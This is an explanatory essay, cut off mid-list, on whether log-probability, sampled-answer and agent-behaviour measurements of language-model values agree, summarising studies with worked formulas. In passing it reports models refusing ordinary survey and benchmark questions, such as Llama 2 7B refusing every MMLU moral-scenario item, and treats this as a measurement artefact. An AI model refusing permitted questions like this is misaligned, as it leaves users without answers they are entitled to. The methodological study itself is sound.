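# Do log-probability measurements of model values agree with what models say and do?

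## Three ways to measure a model's values, and what agreement between them means

Large language models are computer programs that continue text. When people ask them for advice about money, illness, family and politics, the replies tend to favour some considerations over others, such as safety over adventure or loyalty to relatives over fairness to strangers. Researchers call these tendencies a model's values, though the word need not imply an inner life. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines a value representation as just a probability distribution over the answer options for a value-related question, such as how important family is.

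Researchers measure these tendencies in three main ways. They read the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers, have the model write answers and count them, or give it a task to carry out with tools and record what it does. These methods often give different results, so the choice between them is not just a matter of cost. The disagreement matters most after an intervention, meaning anything a developer or user does to change a model's values or conduct, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or a prompt that assigns a persona. If a model's honesty score rises after fine-tuning, for example, the model may now deceive people less, or it may only have become more likely to pick the honest-sounding option on a questionnaire.

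### From tokens to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function, which Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, describe as the primitive that their scoring methods share, turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

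p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A decoding step then picks one token, either the likeliest (greedy decoding) or a random one drawn according to the probabilities (sampling). The program appends that token to the text and the computation starts again. So the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product of one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

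Products of many numbers below 1 become tiny very fast. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

### Scores from probabilities

The cheapest value score needs only one token. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D and asks for a letter. The researcher takes the logits of those four letters at the first position of the reply, ignores the rest of the vocabulary, and applies the softmax to the four alone:

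p(A) = exp(z for A) / [exp(z for A) + exp(z for B) + exp(z for C) + exp(z for D)]

This is the token log-probability score. It involves no randomness, but small details can still make it unreliable. For example, "A" and "A" with a space in front are different tokens, and Shen and colleagues found that using one set of letter tokens instead of the other could change the chosen answer on more than half of the questions.

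Restricting the softmax to the labels also hides how much probability the labels had to begin with. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that models put probability on tokens outside the listed choices. If a model gives 97% to "Sure", 2% to "A" and 0.5% to "B", the token score favours A by 80 to 20, even though A and B together had only 2.5% of the probability.

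The alternative is to score a whole written answer, which gives a sequence log-probability score. The summed version adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's n tokens:

S(a) = Σₜ log P(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Every extra token adds another negative number, so long answers lose. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing by the number of tokens:

s(a) = S(a) / n

Correcting for length can reverse which answer scores higher. If one answer has five tokens, each with probability 0.5, and another has ten tokens, each with probability 0.6, their summed log-probabilities are −3.47 and −5.11, so the short answer scores higher. The long answer scores higher on mean log-probability per token, with −0.51 against −0.69.

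Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, convert scores into a distribution over options by exponentiating each option's mean score and dividing by the total. Shen and colleagues divide each option's inverse perplexity by the total. The two calculations are equivalent because perplexity is exp(−s), where s is the mean score. However, Shen and colleagues showed the model the options and scored strings such as "A. Strongly agree", while Song and colleagues showed only a question and scored a full sentence describing each possible behaviour.

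Neither the sum nor the mean is obviously the right score. The mean is not the log-probability of anything, while the sum is the true log-probability of a string but covers only one exact wording. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability, so a model can give an answer a high probability overall while giving little to any single wording. To correct for this, they reweighted each option by how likely it was in that kind of context without the question. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares raw, length-corrected and prior-corrected scores with scores for option labels, and the predictions depended on which score the researcher picked.

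All of these scores require access to token probabilities. Raza and colleagues note that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, expose the full set of logits, while commercial services return the top few per position or none. Most comparisons involving log-probabilities therefore use open-weight models.

### Counting written answers

The second approach is to let the model reply N times and count how many replies, n, choose a given option:

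p(a) = n / N

Researchers have to extract the model's choice from its text. Shen and colleagues drew ten replies per question and searched each for an option label. When a reply contained no valid option, they split it equally among all the options. This doesn't change the top answer, but it flattens the distribution, so a model that refuses to answer half the time looks half undecided.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a closed answer from a model in simulations of human survey respondents. In some, software allowed the model to output only valid options in a fixed format. In others, the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. In one, it wrote out a probability for every option. The model generates these written probabilities as text, so they need not match its token probabilities.

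When a question is about the model's own values, traits or habits, the answer is a self-report. A further complication with self-reports is that the question itself might produce the answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE", and some turns later asks what the number was. The model answers 7. Its computational state depends only on the text so far, and that text contained no 7 before the question, so the answer does not show that the model had settled on a number earlier.

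### Watching an agent work

Agentic behaviour is what a model does over a multi-step task. *Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. At each step the model receives a context containing instructions, the latest observation and possibly some memory, and writes a response. Software parses the response into an action, the action changes the state of the environment, and the environment returns a new observation. The record of these steps is called a trajectory. Unlike in a questionnaire, early choices can alter what comes later. Cao and colleagues therefore object to tests that replay another participant's history to the model, because the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own odd decisions.

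Song and colleagues had a second language model judge each trajectory without seeing which model had produced it. The judge assigned a label for one behavioural question at a time and cited evidence. One question was whether the agent asks the user for information before its first answer, afterwards, both or never. The researchers tested four candidate judges against human annotators and chose the best, which matched the human majority in 83.5% of 364 cases. Pooling the labels over tasks and repeated runs gives frequencies of the same n/N form as before, but these contain the judge's errors as well as sampling noise.

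### Why one unchanged model gives different scores

The measures can disagree even when nobody has altered the model. The most mundane reason is that replies often don't begin with the option label. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that they commonly begin with a conversational opening such as "Sure", or with a refusal. Current models can strongly favour one opening. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model (one trained to follow requests) put a probability of 0.995 on a single opening token when answering maths problems, and about three in ten million on the twentieth-ranked one. Forcing it to start with a different token made little difference to whether it got the answer right. These were not value questions, but a fixed way of opening a reply seems unlikely to be confined to maths. Where a model has one,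 the first-token distribution reflects how the model usually starts a reply more than which option it would choose.

Temperature is another source of disagreement. It is a setting T that divides every logit before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Values below 1 make likely answers likelier and rare ones rarer. Shen and colleagues give an example with a common setting, five samples at a temperature of 0.7, in which an option with 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing. The arithmetic works out if a single rival holds the other 90%:

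- 0.1 to the power 1/0.7 is 0.037, and 0.9 to the same power is 0.860.
- After rescaling, the option's probability is 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.860), or about 4.2%.
- Five samples all miss it with probability 0.958⁵, or about 81%.

At temperature 1, the chance that five samples would all miss a 10% option is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At temperature 0.7, it would be about 72% if three other options shared the remaining 90% equally. A different split would change that figure, so the chance of seeing a 10% option at this temperature depends on how probability is divided among the others.

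Sampling can also mislead in the opposite direction, by producing an answer to which the model assigns a low probability. Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for treating such an output as the model's preference, and argues that the ordering of the scores matters instead. This is reasonable for a single reply but less persuasive as a general rule, because users receive the sampled text, and an answer with a 10% probability will reach about one user in ten. The problem shrinks with more samples, because at temperature 1 the frequency of an event approaches its probability. If a log-probability score and a frequency still disagree after thousands of samples, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and the two probably measure different events, such as "the reply starts with A" and "the reply ends up choosing A".

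Models that reason before answering widen this gap. Such a model first writes a reasoning trace z and then an answer a. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, give the answer's overall probability as a sum over every trace the model might have written:

m(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(a | x, z)

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) warns that this quantity differs from the probability the model gives to the answer without thinking. Suppose a model gives A 70% and B 30% when it has to answer immediately. When it can reason first, it gives B 98% after 60% of its traces and A 98% after the other 40%. The overall probability of B is then 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 60%. A researcher who skips the reasoning would measure 30%, while one who reads the token probability after a single trace would measure 98% or 2%, depending on the trace.

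Researchers can't sum the answer probabilities over every possible reasoning trace, so they have to sample several traces and average. Ahnert and colleagues sensibly read their reasoning models' option probabilities at the first token after the reasoning, but each reading is conditional on the trace before it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) treats the answer distribution as changing with every step of the trace. On that view, "the probability of the answer" is incomplete without the point in the reasoning at which it was measured.

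### What the scores are scores of

Most questionnaires for models come from human psychology. In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for the welfare of people close to you, and universalism is concern for the welfare of all people and nature. Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement tend to go together and opposites such as power and universalism tend to conflict. The theory is about how a person prioritises the values relative to one another, so results are usually given as a value profile, which scores or ranks all ten.

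The Big Five personality traits are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They describe how someone typically thinks, feels and acts, whereas Schwartz's values describe what someone considers important. Studies of language models often use inventories of both and sometimes don't clearly distinguish traits from values.

It isn't clear how well either carries over to agents. Song and colleagues note that a high openness score doesn't predict whether an agent will explore several alternatives or commit early to one. They also had judge models rate trajectories on Schwartz's ten values. Agreement between judges was 0.383 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.718 for the paper's own behavioural labels. Some of that gap may come from the different rating formats. Still, if judges can't agree on which values a trajectory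 expresses, a mismatch between an agent's questionnaire answers and its behaviour is hard to interpret.

### What it means for two measures to agree

Agreement on a single item is the simplest kind. Mode agreement is the share of questions on which two measures have the same most frequent answer. Distributional similarity compares the full spread of answers, and Song and colleagues compute it as one minus the total variation distance:

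similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Similarity and mode agreement can give opposite results. The distributions (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6) have the same mode but a similarity of only 0.70, while (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) have different modes but a similarity of 0.98. A raw similarity score also needs a baseline, because a score that looks like partial success may be no better than chance. In Song and colleagues' data, answering the questionnaire uniformly at random would give a similarity of 0.581 to the models' observed behaviour and a mode agreement of 33.3%.

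Total variation also ignores the order of the options. A measure that puts all its probability on "very important" is equally far from one that puts it all on "rather important" and one that puts it all on "not at all important". Earth mover's distance accounts for order by counting how many steps the probability has to move. On a four-point scale, that is one step in the first case and three in the second.

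Two measures may differ on many items and still put a model's values in the same order. The usual statistic here is Spearman's rank correlation, where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With ten values, swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings only lowers ρ to 0.988, and ρ has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. A correlation of 0.5 between two Schwartz profiles is therefore weak evidence that they agree. Rank correlation also ignores how high the scores are. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads (a response bias) will score higher on all ten values, with little effect on their order.

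Someone choosing a model needs measures that agree on how models compare, and the same bias can prevent that agreement. Suppose option probabilities give model X 0.8 on benevolence and 0.3 on power, and model Y 0.7 on benevolence and 0.2 on power. Written answers give X 0.6 and 0.4, and Y 0.9 and 0.1. Both measures rank benevolence above power in each model, but option probabilities rank X as more benevolent, while written answers rank Y as more benevolent. Ranking models also requires that the questionnaire measure the same thing in each of them, which psychologists call measurement invariance.

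Finally, measures can agree about the direction and size of a change. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a callous answer from 1% to 5%. Its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rise by about 1.65, from −4.60 to −2.94. A log-probability measure detects this easily. But even after fine-tuning, ten samples at temperature 1 have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no callous answer. A study that drew ten samples before fine-tuning and ten after would have about a 54% chance of finding none in either set. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one callous answer after fine-tuning, a researcher would need 59 samples per question.

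Log-odds can make an important change look small. A rise from 48% to 52% is four percentage points, the same as a rise from 1% to 5%, but in log-odds it is only 0.16, a tenth as much. Yet it changes the most likely answer, so under greedy decoding every user would get a different reply, whereas the rise from 1% to 5% would change no replies. Whether either shift counts as a change in the model's values depends partly on whether it also appears in longer replies and in the model's actions. Agreement between measures before the intervention doesn't settle this, because two measures can rank a model's values identically when the gaps between the values are wide and still disagree about a shift that is small compared with those gaps.

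## Survey questions: option probabilities against written answers

Until about 2024, researchers who gave opinion surveys to language models usually took the most probable option letter at the first token as the model's answer. That year, Wang and colleagues tested whether this letter matched the answer the models went on to write. They gave six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral families 414 questions asking for views on public issues, taken from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Those models are several generations old, so the error rates are out of date, but first-token scores can still be wrong for the same reasons.

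Each model answered every question ten times under greedy decoding, with the options in a different order each time. One of the options was "Refused". The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability. To score the written answers, Wang and colleagues labelled about 2,000 replies by hand and fine-tuned a small model on them. This model labelled 99% of replies correctly, compared with only 55% for a search for the option letter.

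They also varied how firmly the prompt asked for a letter. The loosest version only told the model to select one option. Stricter versions told it to give only a single letter or to start its answer with one, and another showed a sample question ending in "Answer: C".

In Llama 2, the first-token answer differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The Mistral models generally had fewer mismatches. Stricter wording reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but didn't remove it.

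Refusals accounted for many of the mismatches between option probabilities and written answers. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4% of the questions, and the largest refused fewer than 10%. When a reply begins with an apology, the token score is based on the small probability left for the option letters. But many mismatches also occurred when the model did answer.

When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", C had the highest first-token score about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only asked the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly, so the first-token score mostly reflected the letter in the example.

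### Which measure is steadier

Wang and colleagues also used entropy to measure how much a model's answers changed when they reordered the options. Entropy is zero when the model gives the same answer in all ten orders and rises as its answers spread out. The table shows the results under the loosest prompt, next to mismatch rates on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option knowledge questions in 57 subjects.

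| Model | Mismatch on MMLU | Entropy of first-token answers, OpinionQA | Entropy of written answers, OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 1.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Written answers were steadier in every model except Mixtral.

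However, refusals partly explain the low entropy of Llama 2 7B's written answers, because a model that declines a question in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, followed this up by testing four models on MMLU. They shuffled the options, introduced typos, swapped words and added extra options such as "I don't know". Shuffling the options had the largest effect. Under shuffling, Gemma 7B had an entropy of 0.87 on first-token answers and 0.56 on written ones, while Llama 2 7B had 1.04 and 0.68. Mistral 7B, whose first token was usually the option letter, had 0.52 on both. So written answers were much more consistent than first-token answers when the two measures disagreed, but no more consistent when they mostly agreed.

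Part of the problem was that the models often didn't start their answers with an option letter. Llama 2 always started with a space token, and Gemma usually started with "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, written answers also had less option bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it. However, these were knowledge questions, which a capable model can answer consistently by choosing the correct option. It can't do that with opinion questions, which have no correct option.

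Ahnert and colleagues studied a case closer to opinions, in which models simulated survey respondents. They reversed the answer options and switched between lettered and unlettered lists, then measured how consistent the predicted answers were on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27. Allowing only valid options at the first token raised this to 0.53, and having the model write its choice in a fixed structured format (JSON) raised it to 0.74. Having the model answer freely and then classify its own answer scored 0.76. For the smallest models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored higher than the JSON format, at 0.34 compared with 0.18. The models were imitating described people, so these figures are evidence about the scoring methods more than about any values of the models'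 own.

### Option order in census questions

Before the work on written answers, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner had found a problem within first-token scores themselves, reported in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and whether the respondent had given birth in the past year.

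Human answers to these questions differ greatly in how evenly they divide. The sexes split almost equally, while most people answer "no" to the question about giving birth. Yet any one model spread its probability about equally widely on all of them, as if the content hardly mattered. To find out what did matter, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reordered the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and defined a model's A-bias on a question with k options as

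A-bias = P(model picks "A", averaged over all orders) − 1/k

A model that picks "A" 80% of the time on two-option questions, whatever "A" stands for, has an A-bias of 0.3. All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning did not weaken it much. Reversing the order of the two answers to the question about sex switched GPT-2's simulated population between mostly male and mostly female.

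Averaging each answer's probability over the different orders removes this bias. After that adjustment, base models (those without instruction tuning) of every size split their probability almost evenly among the answers to every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

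This undercut a popular use of surveys, working out whose opinions a model represents. If a model answers almost at random, it will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided in its answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too, including the World Values Survey. The 2023 study that introduced OpinionQA had reported that base models were most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Those groups were the most evenly divided within their categories of income, ideology and religion.

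A model can have a preference even when its average is nearly uniform, because averaging probabilities can hide real preferences. Suppose a model favours "yes" over "no" by 1 unit of log-odds, which by itself would give "yes" 73%, and favours the letter A by 4 units. The probability of "yes" is then 99.3% when it is option A and 4.7% when it is option B, which averages to 52%. Averaging the log-odds (5 and −3) instead recovers the preference of 1. This caveat applies mostly to the small models, which had the strongest A-bias. It's also debatable what a good answer would be to some of the questions, such as those about sex or health insurance, since a language model has neither.

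### Three scoring methods on the World Values Survey

Shen and colleagues (2025) added sequence scores, which the earlier studies had left out. They took 206 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values and beliefs, and scored each one by token probability, sequence perplexity and ten replies sampled at temperature 1. The instruction-tuned models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters and included Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Falcon and Bloomz. The researchers also tested the text-completion versions of some of these models.

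They wrote every question in three prompt styles:

- The default style gave an instruction, the question and the options, and ended with "Answer:".
- The prefixed style began the model's reply for it, with "Certainly! I would select option", so that a letter would naturally come next.
- The one-shot style first showed a solved question with no bearing on values, about which animal lives in the water.

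Separately, they reversed the order of the options, so that "Very important" moved from A to D, and replaced the letters with labels such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. For these tests they averaged each method's distributions over the three prompt styles, to isolate the effect of the options from that of the wording.

Two statistics summarise the changes. The mismatch rate is one minus the mode agreement. Here it compares a method with itself under two versions of the prompt, whereas the mismatch rates of Wang and colleagues compared first tokens with written answers. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares whole distributions. It measures how far each of two distributions P and Q lies from their midpoint M:

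M = ½ (P + Q)

JS divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The distance is the square root of the divergence and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no option. Like total variation distance, it can be large even when the top answer stays the same and tiny even when the top answer changes.

All three methods gave considerably different results after changes that should not have mattered. Larger models were more consistent with every method. Shen and colleagues judged sequence perplexity the most robust overall. Across prompt styles, it had the lowest Jensen-Shannon distance in every model and a lower mismatch rate in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. It was also the most stable when the order or labels changed.

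Neither of the other two methods was consistently better across prompt styles, which goes against the earlier finding that written answers are steadier. Written answers were steadier than token probabilities in the Llama and Qwen families when the order or labels of the options changed. The prefixed style may explain some of the difference from the 2024 results, because it puts the letter in the position where token probabilities are measured.

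Models that were sensitive to prompt style were usually also sensitive to option order and labels. The correlation between the two mismatch rates was 0.90 for token probabilities, 0.93 for written answers and 0.65 for sequence scores. Researchers who use several prompts therefore still need to shuffle the options.

### Why sequence scores move less

Some of the stability of sequence scores may come from the formula. Once a model has written the "A." of "A. Strongly agree", the remaining words are easy to copy from the options in the prompt, so their log-probabilities are close to zero. If copying were perfect, the mean log-probability over n tokens would be log p(A) / n, and exponentiating it would give p(A) to the power 1/n, which is the same as reading the letter's probability at temperature n.

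If a model gives 90% probability to the first of two options regardless of content, and each answer is four tokens long, the token score is (0.9, 0.1). Reversing the options changes it to (0.1, 0.9), a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.73. The sequence score is (0.63, 0.37), and the same reversal gives a distance of only 0.23, even though the top answer flips in both cases.

Unequal option lengths can also stop the top answer from flipping. Suppose one option has four tokens, the other has six, and the model gives whichever comes first a probability of 55%. The top answer by token score changes when the order is reversed. The sequence score is higher for the longer option in both orders, by 0.875 to 0.861 when that option comes second and 0.905 to 0.819 when it comes first. The top answer stays the same only because dividing the log-probability by six shrinks the penalty more than dividing it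 by four.

The effect would be weaker in real models than in these examples, because real models don't copy with complete certainty. But it fits the finding that sequence scores had smaller distances in every model and lowered mismatch rates less consistently. Similarly, most text-completion models had smaller distances than their instruction-tuned versions but higher mismatch rates, which Shen and colleagues attribute to options with nearly equal probabilities.

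### The space before the letter

The leading space had the largest single effect in the study and could change over half the answers. This happened because some models, such as Bloomz, put more probability on "A" with a space before it than on "A" without one. Written answers were unaffected, since a reader or a search program treats both as the same letter. Shen and colleagues counted both forms in their main experiments, so this problem doesn't explain their other results.

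*Mind the Gap* (2025) traces the problem to the way prompts end. In the list of options, the letter D starts a line and has no space before it, but after "Answer:" the usual continuation is a space followed by D. Llama 3.1 encodes these differently, as token 35 without the space and token 423 with it. Using the token with the space raised MMLU accuracy for all 15 models, mostly by less than three percentage points. On another benchmark, the gain for Qwen 2.5 72B exceeded 11%. The choice of token also changed which model ranked first on MMLU. Compared with these figures, a change in more than half the answers looks like a worst case, though value questions often lack the clear favourite that knowledge questions usually have.

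A simple remedy is to add the probabilities of the two forms, as *RBCorr* (2026) does before correcting for response bias. Adding them can itself create a small disagreement with the written answer. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the example of an option whose two forms each have a probability of 0.25 and a rival whose single form has a probability of 0.40. The first option has the higher total, 0.50, but greedy decoding produces the second. The sum is the better estimate of how often the model would choose each option when sampled at temperature 1.

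### Ratings of actions

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted anything outside the survey. For each question they had GPT-4-turbo write ten everyday scenarios, each with two actions that expressed opposite values. In one scenario for a question about the importance of family, a person's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the home. The person either starts preparing a room or suggests an assisted living facility nearby. GPT-4 then checked that each scenario was realistic, relevant and likely to divide people by their values.

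The models rated how much they favoured each action. The researchers grouped the survey options into two opposing ends, took the probability at each end, and correlated it with the rating of the matching action. For example, a model might put a probability of 0.7 on the "important" end and rate preparing the room at 8.

The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, whichever method produced the survey score. With written answers, the correlation reached about 0.4 in two Qwen models, and in some smaller or less capable models the correlation was negative or indistinguishable from zero. A correlation of 0.3 means the survey score accounts for 9% of the variation in the ratings.

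However, the models only rated scenarios and did not act in them. A model that approves of a fictional person taking in their in-laws has answered another survey question in a different format. The weak correlation shows that two kinds of stated preference hardly agree, but it doesn't show how either relates to behavior. Noise in the ratings would also lower the correlation, as would scenarios that don't capture the value being measured. For example, someone who thinks family is very important might still choose assisted living for their in-laws because the care is better.

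### When probabilities and sampled answers agree

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reports a result that looks like the opposite of the mismatch found in 2024. Contreras asked models to rate statements about their own typical behaviour from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The prompt required a JSON object with the single key "answer" and a whole number as its value. Each model rated each statement 30 times at temperature 1, in a new conversation each time, and the score was the mean.

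Seven of the models also returned token probabilities: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. For these, Contreras computed a probability-weighted score as well:

score = Σₖ k × p(k)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.6 and 0.2 to the answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, its weighted score is 3.95. The mean correlation between the weighted scores and the sampled means was .999.

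Newer models follow instructions better, but the design explains much of the contrast. In 2024, the first token often belonged to a greeting or a refusal, so its probabilities were not those of the choice in the text. In a JSON reply, the number has a fixed place, and the program samples the answer from the probabilities at that place. Refusals were below 0.1% in every model, and 99.96% of all replies contained a usable number. Numbers may also avoid the problem with spaces. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly the same with either convention when the labels were numerals, because its tokeniser keeps the space and the numeral separate.

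Under these conditions, the mean of many samples has to approach the weighted score. The expected correlation depends on the variance V of the true scores across items and the variance σ² of repeated answers to one item:

r ≈ √( V / (V + σ²/30) )

This reaches .999 when σ is about a quarter of the spread between items, so the result mainly confirms that 30 samples were enough and that the answers were fairly consistent.

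A correlation between mean scores is also less sensitive to small differences than a mismatch rate. If one method splits its probability 51 to 49 between "agree" and "strongly agree" and another splits it 49 to 51, their mean scores are only 0.02 apart, which would barely affect the correlation. The earlier studies would count this as a full mismatch because the top answers differ.

This agreement supports using sampled answers when a service doesn't provide option probabilities. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reads the probabilities of the numbers 1 to 5 where they are available and otherwise takes ten samples at temperature 1. With a fixed reply format, both methods should estimate the same quantity, although the standard error of a ten-sample mean is about 1.7 times that of a 30-sample mean. With free replies, the substitution would bring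 back the problems seen in 2024.

### Stable scores that measure the wrong thing

Shen and colleagues point out that a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly robust but uninformative. Similarly, in *Look at the Text*, Llama 2 7B's written answers to MMLU's moral scenarios questions showed no option bias because the model refused to answer all 895 of them.

A valid score should also change when there is a reason for it to. Shen and colleagues tested this by assigning the models personas from six countries and checking whether their answers moved towards those of real respondents there. In most models, token probabilities moved the most. The written answers of Falcon, Mistral and Llama 3.1 70B changed much less. Ten samples can miss a real shift, so written answers can look stable only because they are a coarse measure. But the coarse measure may be the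 relevant one for users, since a shift that almost never changes the reply makes little difference to them.

A steady score can also come from a task that doesn't bring out the behaviour of interest. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave models personas of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant backgrounds and tested them on MMLU, a knowledge test. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only two remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In a separate check on Llama 3.1 8B, log-likelihood scores varied less than scores of generated answers (average standard deviation 0.013 against 0.020). But when users with the same kinds of background asked for advice on what salary to request, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, often with lower figures for women than for men. Scoring MMLU more precisely would not have revealed this bias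 in the advice.

The same limit applies to the .999 result, which compares two ways of scoring one answer to one prompt. Across all 25 models in that study, questionnaire scores had a mean correlation of only .09 with human ratings of the models' open-ended replies.

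## Everyday requests: questionnaire scores against the probability of whole replies

People ask chatbots for advice about problems such as loneliness, an absent husband or a friend who has started taking drugs. They rarely ask a chatbot to rate statements about itself, as psychological questionnaires do. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's questionnaire scores match the values it favours when it answers requests for advice. They gave eight open-weight models standard psychological questionnaires, then measured the probability each model assigned to 520 prewritten replies to 104 real queries. (*AgentHabit* is a separate study whose first author is also named Song.)

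The questionnaire profiles and the probability profiles had little in common, and the paper concludes that questionnaires mischaracterise the models. But the reply probabilities have problems too, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires.

### How human raters tied replies to values

The queries and replies come from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which draws 26 queries from each of four sources: two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the Dear Abby advice column. GPT-4o then wrote five replies to each query, under instructions to use 25 to 50 words per reply and express views that were realistic "yet polarizing".

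The researchers first told GPT-4o to write replies that reflected a particular value, but only 9 of 80 such replies appealed to people who held that value. Labels in two older datasets did little better when the researchers checked them against real people's values. So the researchers stopped deciding in advance what a reply expresses, and asked people with known values which replies they liked.

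The 681 participants rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts on a six-point scale, with about 46 people rating each reply. They then filled in a short values questionnaire (PVQ-21) and a short personality questionnaire (BFI-10). For every reply, Han and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the ratings and each of 15 questionnaire scores, covering Schwartz's ten values and the Big Five traits. They kept only correlations that had an absolute value above 0.3 and were significant at the 5% level.

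Some results make intuitive sense, such as the correlation of 0.53 between conformity and ratings of a reply that advises a student with a drug-using friend to ask a trusted adult to step in. Others are puzzling. Ratings of a reply to "What is love?" that describes love as emotional connection and dedication correlated positively with power (0.33) and negatively with benevolence (−0.31). The same was true of a reply that tells a lonely person to contact family and old friends. The tags are based on who liked a reply, so they don't necessarily describe the values it expresses.

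Some tags are probably due to chance. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.3 is only just significant, and chance would produce one at least that large about 4.3% of the time. Of the 7,800 correlations, 836 passed the threshold, but about 330 would have passed even if no reply were related to any value or trait.

Han and colleagues point out that when a reply correlated with several values in the same direction, those values were usually neighbours on Schwartz's circle. This is weaker support than it looks, because people who score high on one value tend to score high on its neighbours, so a reply that correlates with benevolence by chance will often correlate with universalism too.

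### From replies to a value profile

Song and colleagues used eight instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. For the questionnaire profiles, they gave the models the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which respondents rate how much a described person is like them. They also used the 44-item and 10-item versions of the Big Five Inventory (BFI), in which respondents rate how far they agree with descriptions of themselves such as "is talkative". The researchers presented the answer options to each model in both orders and averaged the results.

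For the probability profiles, the model received a query with an instruction to respond naturally. It did not see the prewritten replies. The calculation then had four steps:

1. Treat each prewritten reply as if the model had written it, and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
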